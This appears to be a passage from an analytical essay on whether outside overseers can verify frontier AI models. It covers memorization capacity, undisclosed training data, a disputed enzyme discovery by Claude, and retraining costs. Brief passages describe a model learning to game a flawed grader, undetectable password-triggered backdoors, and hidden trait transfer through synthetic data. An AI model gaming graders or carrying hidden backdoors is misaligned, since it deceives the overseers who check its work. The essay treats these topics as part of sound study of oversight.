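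Grammar is a more natural example. In "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", the last word has to agree with "adults", although "Victoria" is closer. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences from which models learn 15 such patterns. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and estimated how much each sentence contributed to a model's preference for the grammatical version. They then excluded every sentence in which their hand-written rules detected the pattern itself, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

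When they removed those 60,000 sentences and retrained the models, accuracy fell for all 15 patterns. It fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. Removing the sentences that supported a different pattern usually had little effect, with a median drop of 0.3 points. The models had therefore learned each pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it.

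An overseer who suspects a particular regularity can test for it in the corpus herself, often with little computation. But she cannot cite a single source for it, because the evidence is spread across tens of thousands of sentences. She also has to think of the regularity first, whereas training picks up huge numbers of regularities without anyone specifying what to look for.

### How much text the weights can hold

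A model learns patterns from its training text, but its weights cannot store all of that text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they can store. The researchers trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token from 2,048 possibilities, so every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorized part of a string can predict it better, so the string can be encoded in fewer bits. The researchers counted the saved bits as memorized. Random strings share no patterns, so the saving could not come from generalization.

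As the researchers added more strings, the total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower limit, since training may not find the best possible weights. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

Other experiments have produced lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter for one family of models trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights for an existing model, and measured 2 bits per parameter on one model, though the true capacity may be higher. Measured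 capacity evidently depends on the material, the length of training and the design of the network.

Even at the highest of these figures, a model can store very little of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. The 100-billion-parameter model in the first section's worked example, trained on 10 trillion tokens, could hold 0.036 bits per token. If the best available compression needed 3 bits per token, it could store about 1.2% of its training text. This assumes that the figure from small models also applies to large ones, and that the model uses none of its capacity for anything else.

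The capacity for separate facts looks much larger. The same model could hold 360 billion bits, enough for 40 billion founding years at 9 bits each. The real number would be far lower, because the model also has to store which institution each year belongs to and everything it knows about language. But a model can lose nearly all the wording of its training text and still retain an enormous number of facts.

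Li's results suggest that facts and skills use this capacity differently. Li tested 93 open models of known size on about 1,300 questions about obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Small models have meanwhile become much better at tasks such as reasoning. Better training methods can fit a skill into fewer weights, but they can't reduce the space needed to store a fact, such as a founding year, that can't be derived from anything else.

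Models also reproduce some passages word for word. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the share of text that models memorize rises roughly with the logarithm of their size. But completing a passage correctly doesn't prove the model stored it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large text collections without duplicates, the models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

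### Whether a model is compressed public text

People sometimes describe a language model as compressed public text. Li calls the leading models "compressed images" of what experts publish. This is partly a metaphor, but prediction and compression have an exact mathematical connection, which goes back to Shannon.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. A standard method called arithmetic coding uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, which matches Shannon's measure of information. The whole text takes about

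log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + … + log₂(1/pₙ)

bits, where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Training a language model minimizes the average of these same terms over the training text. Better prediction and better compression are therefore the same thing.

The receiver needs both the model and the transmitted bits to reconstruct the text exactly. At 3 bits per token, the transmitted bits for ten trillion tokens would take 3.75 terabytes, while the weights of the 100-billion-parameter model take 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. In the two-part code described earlier, the weights hold the regularities and the transmitted bits hold the unpredictable details. Someone who downloads the model gets only the weights, so for them the compression is lossy.

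The training objective also affects which details are lost. Storing a founding year that appears once in the corpus can reduce the total loss by at most about 9 bits out of 30 trillion. Storing a grammatical pattern that saves a tenth of a bit in a billion places reduces it by 100 million bits. When capacity is limited, using weights to store the pattern therefore lowers the average loss far more than using them to store the year. Facts repeated in many documents fall between these extremes, which fits the finding that models store more when each fact appears more often in the training data.

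A language model can fill in missing detail with something specific, whereas a heavily compressed photograph looks blurred where detail is missing. GPT-4o, for example, made up the names of Hackergame challenges. It had presumably learned what such names look like without retaining the real ones.

A model can also give correct answers that its training text never contained. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model adding two numbers whose sum it has never seen. Generalization makes this possible, but it also produces false conclusions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give bird names from the nineteenth century began to act as though it were living in that century. The training examples fit both a narrow rule about bird names and a broad one about the date, and the model's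 behaviour followed the broad one.

A language model's answer may have no original in the training text, and describing the model as a compression of that text can mislead an overseer by suggesting that every answer has one. An answer may be a correct inference, a false one, or an invented detail, and all three can sound equally confident. An overseer who had the training text could look for evidence, but failing to find a matching passage would not show that the answer was wrong. Developers also train models on private data and human ratings, so the training material is not always public.

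## Training ingredients that are not public

The argument that an overseer lacks only computation depends on its second premise, that the inputs to training are public. This is false for the leading commercial language models, whose developers combine public web text with purchased, private and deliberately secret material. But a missing ingredient doesn't always mean that the overseer lacks information, because she can buy some ingredients and work out others by experiment.

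| Ingredient | Why an overseer usually lacks it | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed and purchased text | The developer paid for it and rarely lists it | The same books and articles, at a price |
| Users' conversations | They are private | None for what particular users revealed |
| Human ratings | The developer keeps them | New ratings from similar people |
| Expert-written answers | The developer keeps them | Other experts, or computation where a proof can settle the answer |
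| Training tasks and graders | The developer keeps them | New tasks, without the flaws of the originals |
| Text from unreleased models | Nobody outside can run the model | A similar model, if she has its inputs |
| Data selection | Descriptions are vague | Filters found by experiment |
| Recipe | The developer keeps it | Settings found by experiment |
| Random secrets | The developer hides them on purpose | None |

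### Unpublished, withdrawn and unidentified material

Some of these ingredients were never published, such as the ratings that a developer's contractors give to a model's answers and the protein structures that drug companies keep private.

Other material was public when the developer collected it but has since become unavailable. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Many site owners have also restricted AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages). Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that within a year such restrictions came to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. These restrictions are only requests, which a crawler can ignore, but an overseer who respects them can't collect pages that a developer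 gathered freely in 2022 unless a public archive kept a copy.

A third possibility is that the material is public but the developer doesn't say which parts it used. Suppose an overseer has an archive of every page the developer could have chosen from. By the data processing inequality, the chosen pages cannot contain more information about the world than the whole archive does, so with enough computation she could reach any conclusion about the world that the chosen pages support. She still couldn't work out this particular model's mistakes without more information, because they depend on which pages it saw and how often.

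### Purchased text and users' conversations

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that almost all models train on public data and that developers are close to exhausting it. Developers have therefore licensed text from news publishers and online platforms, usually on undisclosed terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. A subscriber can read most of the same articles, so Amazon mainly gains permission to use them and a convenient copy.

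Books are similar. In June 2025 the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic described how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. An overseer with enough money and a list of the titles could buy these books too, along with any other text that is sold to the public. The case also concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled it for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and agreed to destroy the downloaded files. The overseer faces an information gap only when an owner sells an unpublished archive to one developer and nobody else.

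Users' conversations are much harder to replace. OpenAI reported that people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At 100 tokens per message, six weeks of messages would exceed the ten trillion training tokens in the first section's worked example. Developers train on only some of their users' conversations. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would train new models on consumer chats unless the user opted out, but not on business customers' data.

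An overseer without these conversations can still learn some of their general patterns, such as what people usually mean by a vague request, from public collections like WildChat, which dates from 2024 and contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT. But users also mention things that nobody has published, including test results, business plans and drafts of scientific papers. The overseer could not calculate these from public data or get them from newly recruited volunteers, who would write about their own affairs.

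### Ratings, expert answers and training tasks

Developers use human ratings to set a model's tone and to decide which requests it refuses, yet these ratings contain little information. Meta disclosed in 2023 that it had collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models. In each comparison, a person chose the better of two answers. Each choice holds at most one bit, so all of them would fit in 180 kilobytes. The raters also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, which adds a little. By comparison, the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

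An overseer can't calculate what the raters chose, but she can estimate it by asking other people. OpenAI reported in 2022 that two of the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time. If she hired similar people, a new rating would match an original one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. If both options were equally likely to win, about 0.84 bits of uncertainty would still remain about each original choice.

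Most of that uncertainty is noise. A second group of similar raters would produce much the same averages over thousands of comparisons, and a model trained on their choices would probably behave similarly. Raters with different instructions or from a different culture might consistently prefer something else, and the overseer couldn't measure the difference without some of the original ratings. To assemble a similar group, she would need to know where the developer recruited its raters and what it told them. Wan and colleagues include questions about both in their index.

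Developers also pay specialists to write example answers and grading rubrics. Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. What the overseer lacks without this material depends on the subject. A mathematician's solution follows from public axioms, so the overseer could work it out independently. But a nurse's account of how patients react to bad news records observations, so the overseer would have to ask other nurses.

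Developers increasingly train models on tasks as well as text. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader, usually another program, scores the result. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2025 that it had used more than 1,800 task environments and 85,000 prompts to train its V3.2 model. In September 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year.

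An overseer can write her own tasks and train a model with similar skills if the grader only has to check a proof or run a program, but she can't recreate the developer's mistakes. Suppose one private test accepts any program that prints 42, and the model learns to print the expected result instead of computing it. If the overseer's own tests didn't have this flaw, her model would probably not pick up the habit, and she would have no reason to suspect it in the original. Flaws in graders arise by chance, and one such flaw might matter more to her than everything the good graders taught the model.

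### Synthetic text, filters and settings

A growing share of training text comes from other models, some of them unreleased. In 2025, Meta used Behemoth, a larger model that outsiders could not access at the time, to help train Llama 4 Maverick. Like AlphaFold's predicted structures, a model's output contains no information about the world beyond what went into the model. Synthetic text therefore creates only a computation gap when all those inputs are public, but if private ratings shaped the model that wrote it, their influence can pass to the model trained on it.

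Reading the synthetic text may not reveal that influence. In a 2025 experiment on subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. An overseer who received every synthetic document but not the model that wrote them could therefore miss something the documents taught.

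In practice, developers select web pages for training with filters, which are small programs that score each page. Anyone with the filter and the pages can repeat the selection. Recording an arbitrary choice of a tenth of ten billion pages would take far more space than the filter, about 0.47 bits per page or nearly 600 megabytes in total. An overseer who doesn't have the filter can try several, train a model on each one's selection, and keep the filter whose model best predicts new text.

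The recipe is also short. Fifty settings with eight plausible values each take only 150 bits to write down. Trying every combination would require about 10⁴⁵ training runs, but engineers need far fewer because they can test settings on small models and discard the bad ones early. Even so, these experiments make up a large part of what developers spend on computing.

Search works only if the overseer can tell which of two settings is better. For language models, she can compare settings by measuring how well the resulting models predict unseen public text. But she can't learn from that test how heavily a developer weighed helpfulness against caution, or which subjects it removed because it considered them dangerous. These decisions may amount to only a few bits, but she lacks that information, and trying every possible balance would not show her which one the developer chose.

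Random secrets are an extreme case. A developer could train a model to behave differently when a prompt contains a password of 128 random bits. The public data doesn't depend on the password, so no calculation from that data could make one value more likely than another. Having the weights might not help anyone find the backdoor in practice either. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone training certain simple kinds of model could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would detect, even with full access to the weights. The random seed for a model's starting weights also can't be calculated from public data, but it matters much less.

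### What developers disclose

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, they must name the main public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content. They must also say whether they used licensed data, users' data or synthetic data. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

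A completed template would help an overseer who doesn't know which public material was used, because she would know where to start collecting. She still couldn't rebuild the dataset from it, because the template doesn't require a list of individual pages and developers may give the amount of text as a range. The middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of ten thousand. Developers also don't have to release the ratings, tasks or licensed texts themselves.

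Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Of these indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data. Those 12 include separate questions on usage data, licensed data, new human-written data and synthetic data. The average overall score was 40.69.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
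|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM had the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest of 2025, at 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about the data behind their models, while IBM lets outside parties such as auditors see its data. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points for disclosing inputs as the other nine.

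The average score had been 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025, so part of the fall may be due to harder questions, but some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6×10²³ FLOP but gave no such figure in 2025. The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to compile the other six, including Anthropic's. The models they assessed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are no longer the companies' latest.

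A developer that releases a model's weights may still disclose little about what went into training it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but their average score was only 30. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models, not about the training data.

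Even a company that scored 100 might not have released enough for an overseer to repeat the training. A company can satisfy most of the indicators by describing an ingredient, and only a few concern access to the data or the code. The questions about human-written data cover only the five largest sources by volume. Ratings that fit in 180 kilobytes could easily fall outside the top five, even if they determined when the model refuses a request.

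### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. A biologist in Copenhagen responded that his team had already been studying it and had shared unpublished work with Claude. If Claude found the system using DNA databases alone, an outsider with the same databases lacked only the computation. But the outsider might also have lacked information if the team's work had entered Claude's training data.

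The system consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Nobody knows what ART does. The technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes ART as a new family that Claude identified by examining the DNA directly.

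*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 one instruction, to look for new systems of this type in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents (copies of the model working on separate tasks) collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 possible partner families and wrote 19 reports. The discovery began when one agent looked at the raw DNA around an unusual enzyme and noted that repeats were visible "by eye". Before writing its report, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether known systems had anything similar, and looked for earlier publications.

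Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction. They were more involved afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report as saying that in the second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

Copenhagen biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre told The New York Times that his team had been studying the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the large viruses that carry them, and hadn't yet published its findings. It regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini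 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that Mestre's central question is whether the model reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with help from his team's work.

He later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Even so, *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that he said he would stop using Claude.

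Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If accurate, this rules out the route that worried Mestre, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. In the statement as quoted, Anthropic also doesn't explain how its claim fits with its August 2025 terms, which allowed it to train on some consumer chats.

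The session transcripts favour Anthropic's account. Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which helps explain how an agent could recognize the pattern once it was looking at the sequence. Both are weaker evidence about why the agent examined that stretch of DNA. Picking out one of 200,000 enzyme clusters takes fewer than 18 bits, so even a passing remark in the training data could in principle have steered it there.

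Mestre's work also makes an independent discovery more plausible, because it shows that people could find the repeats without Mythos 5. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". A model may not need a private hint to find a pattern that several specialists have already noticed. This supports the view that ART could be discovered from the data, but weakens the claim that nobody had noticed it before.

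Prior knowledge could also have come from Anthropic's staff. The company says one team does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, and Recul cites a biologist who notes that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. If such experts wrote training tasks about these enzymes, the model could have learned where to look without seeing any user's conversation. Nobody has shown that they did, but Anthropic's denial is about user transcripts and doesn't rule this out.

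An outsider who now knows where the repeats are can confirm them in the DNA sequence, but that doesn't show where the idea came from. To find out, Anthropic or an auditor with access could search the training data for the team's nickname and for descriptions of the repeats. They could also repeat the search that found ART, using a model trained before the team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If that model found ART, the conversations weren't necessary. If it failed, the reason might be that the older model was less capable.

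## What it costs to train an equivalent model again

Before an overseer can estimate the cost of a second training run, she has to decide what the second model must share with the first. She might want the same weights, the same test performance, or the same particular conclusions. Any of these is more expensive to reproduce if she doesn't have the developer's recipe.

Identical weights are the strictest target. To get them, she would need the original data in the original order, the same random seeds, and hardware that rounds every sum the same way. Running the same program twice often produces different weights. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is an open program that trains small language models on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The project's log, *Leaderboard*, records seven runs of one unchanged command in March 2026. Their scores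 on CORE, which combines 22 tests, ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. The aim was to beat the 0.2565 scored by OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), and three of the seven runs fell short.

Nearly all published costs are for matching a model's test score, because that is easier to achieve and verify than matching its answers. But two models with the same score can give different answers. If each answers 80% of the questions correctly, they might both be right on as few as 60%.

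An overseer usually needs a retrained model to reproduce the original's particular conclusions. If one model flags two drugs as dangerous together, she wants to know whether a second model, trained independently on the same evidence, gives the same warning. In chess, a retrained model of equal strength comes close to reproducing the original's conclusions, because the rules determine which positions are won. A language model trained on different documents could match the first model's score without learning anything about either drug. Identical weights matter mainly to someone who wants to check the developer's account of how it trained the model.

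### Go and chess

DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go used 5,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, for several days. Wu (2020) estimates the total at about 41 TPU-years in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years.

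At $3 per GPU-hour, ELF's run would cost about $1.9 million and KataGo's about $37,000. Both figures are probably too high, because $3 is a 2026 price for a newer and much faster GPU, but the ratio of about 50 between them doesn't depend on the price.

Much of KataGo's reduction in computation came from running full searches on fewer turns. None of it came from information about how people play, because KataGo started from random play and used no human games. A self-play game gives the network only one final result to learn from, however long the program searches on each move. KataGo therefore ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns, at first with 600 simulations, and a quick search of 100 simulations on the rest. That averages 225 simulations per turn instead of 600, so the same computation produces more than twice as many games. Only the turns with a full search went into the training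 data, because quick searches are a poor guide to which moves are best.

Another improvement made each game more informative. KataGo's network had to predict both the winner and which player would own each point on the board at the end. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, training could correct its prediction for that corner directly. If training had used only the result, the network would have needed many more games to locate the mistake.

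Wu showed that KataGo plays better than ELF, but did not show that it evaluates positions the same way. KataGo also trained on several board sizes and with some of the rules varied, so its network learned things that ELF's network didn't need to learn.

Training a chess network has also become cheap. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained one from random weights in two and a half days on a single eight-GPU machine, which would cost $1,440 at $3 per GPU-hour. The run used 3.25 million games and roughly 100 billion simulations, less than a tenth of AlphaZero's games and about a thirty-fifth of its simulations.

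Braun's program reached a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less, and only 1,658 without search. Both ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 with a fixed search limit, so they aren't comparable with ratings from other tests. Nobody has played this program against AlphaZero, and the result shows that a very strong chess program is cheap to reproduce, not that AlphaZero itself costs $1,440. The $1,440 also excludes Braun's experiments with ideas that failed or weren't worth their cost.

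### Proteins

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, a week for the main stage and four days for refinement. At the time, Google charged about $8 an hour for eight such cores, so an outsider would have paid around $34,000 for the same training run.

Later engineers mostly used more hardware to save time. In 2024 an NVIDIA team described ScaleFold, a faster version of OpenFold that completed the main stage of training in 10 hours on up to 2,080 H100 GPUs. That is at most 20,800 GPU-hours, or about $62,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Boltz-1, an open model from MIT with accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's, took about a quarter of the computing time that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 3, according to the Boltz-1 paper.

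These costs are low because the measurements are free to download. At half a year per structure and $50,000 per year of laboratory work, the 100,000 structures available by 2021 would have cost $2.5 billion to measure, over 70,000 times as much as the training run. The five drug companies' 20,167 private structures would cost about $500 million to measure again at the same rate. Cheaper GPUs would not reduce that cost unless simulation became good enough to replace laboratory measurement.

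### Language models, from GPT-2 to the frontier

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPUs for a week, at about $8 an hour each, so the run cost about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, nanochat's author, that by January 2026 a model that scored better than GPT-2 could be trained in 3.04 hours for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware, software, algorithms and data all contributed, according to Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*.

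The record has since fallen further. The costs below assume $24 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Date in 2026 | Training time | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | 3.04 hours | $73 | First entry |
| February 2 | 2.91 hours | $70 | Less precise arithmetic |
| February 5 | 2.76 hours | $66 | More text per training step |
| March 4 | 2.02 hours | $48 | Different training text |
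| March 9 | 1.80 hours | $43 | Changes found by an AI system |
| March 14 | 1.65 hours | $40 | More changes found by an AI system |

programmerraja, in *Nanochat*, reports that Claude found the last two sets of changes in two rounds of research on its own. The March 14 entry was still the latest when RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects, described the leaderboard in June. At $40, the cost is less than a thousandth of what it was in 2019.

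The largest single gain came from switching to ClimbMix, a text collection that NVIDIA assembled using many small training runs. Anyone who downloads it benefits from those runs without paying for them. These records are for matching GPT-2's score. OpenAI never released the text GPT-2 was trained on, so every nanochat model was trained on different text and may not have learned the same facts.

A frontier run is larger by a factor of about ten million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The January nanochat run took 4.3×10¹⁹. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning such figures into dollars:

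cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a GPU can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves. With a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴, a utilization of 35% and a price of $2 an hour, Grok 4's compute would take about 400 million GPU-hours and cost about $800 million. Scaling up nanochat's $73 in proportion to compute gives about $840 million. At 15% utilization and $3 an hour, the least favourable values in Denain and Wu's main range, the cost would be $2.8 billion.

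A developer that owns its chips pays less than these rental prices. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates of hardware and energy costs and, as of July 2026, puts the most expensive run, Grok 4, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. That figure may be out of date, because Grok 4 appeared in July 2025 and Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Some widely used models cost much less. Epoch cites comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

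At this size, hardware is an obstacle as well as money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's, would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. OpenAI needed many of those to serve its users. A regulator with the money would still have to find a data center with that many GPUs free for months.

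### What the final run leaves out

The cost of a final training run is what someone would pay to repeat it if they already knew what to do. Developers first spend heavily to find that out by comparing settings on smaller models, generating synthetic data, and training models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of the computing budget this takes. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they used the research spending the companies disclosed when they went public in January 2026. They then estimated the training compute of the models each company released, allowing a one-quarter delay between spending and release. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate.

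| Company and period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of its training compute to one video model, whose cost they could only estimate as between $5 million and $51 million. They also measured spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use GPUs less efficiently than a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

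Repeating the final training runs of OpenAI's 2024 models would have cost an outsider with every recipe and all the data about $480 million in computing. An outsider with no recipes, who needed as much trial and error as OpenAI, would have spent the whole $5 billion. Neither sum includes salaries or purchased data. A newcomer's actual cost should fall between the two, because some of OpenAI's research served later models or produced nothing useful, and a newcomer can skip experiments whose results are now public. Even so, a recipe that would fit in a small file may have cost several times as much to develop as the training run that used it.

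Budgets have grown since then. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research computing in 2025 at $4.1 billion, the amount The Information reported that the company spent on training models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Even for tiny models, searching for a training recipe costs far more than using it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents improve the recipe for one small language model. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the search cost about $42,000, nearly as much as training GPT-2 did in 2019. An average run took 1.4 GPU-hours and cost about $4. Anyone who reads the resulting recipe can now use it for the price of one run.

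### Waiting for the price to fall

An overseer who can't afford a run today could wait. If the cost of matching a given model falls by a factor r each year, a run that costs C now will fit a budget B after

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r) years

If training costs fall 2.5-fold a year, as in the GPT-2 trend, someone with a $1 million budget would have to wait ln(500) ÷ ln(2.5) = 6.21 ÷ 0.92, or about 6.8 years, to repeat a $500 million run. If she also had to repeat $5 billion worth of research, she would wait about 9.3 years. Either way, the developer will probably have retired the model long before then.

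The GPT-2 trend may not apply to a frontier model, because it began with a 2019 recipe that left much room for improvement. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, studied a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6. By June, an AI system had cut the record to 77 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

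Frontier developers already use many of the published techniques that helped the NanoGPT contestants catch up, so reducing the cost of retraining a 2026 frontier model would depend more on new ideas and cheaper hardware. METR cites two analyses of progress since the original GPT-2, and both find that the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. At a factor of 1.65, the cost of repeating the $500 million run would take over 12 years to fall to $1 million if hardware prices stayed the same.

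The compute saved by a better method can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. For the largest training budgets of 2017, the estimate is about 77 times. Most of the other improvements tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

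This could make the GPT-2 trend wrong in either direction. Proportional savings will be larger on a frontier run than on a small one if the next big improvement resembles the transformer, and smaller if most new ideas are tricks that work only on small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are long extrapolations.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough training compute to exploit them. New algorithms would then improve the largest models without making an existing level of performance any cheaper to reach, and the overseer's costs would fall only as fast as hardware prices. The history of GPT-2 was clearly not that extreme, but some of the progress at the frontier could be of this kind.

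Secrecy could also slow the fall in training costs for outsiders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models the improvements as benefiting every developer, but notes that leading companies may keep their best methods and data to themselves. Its main argument, that cheaper models eventually catch up, requires only that some progress be shared, but an overseer who has to judge a particular model can't wait for cheaper ones to catch up.

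### Copying the model instead

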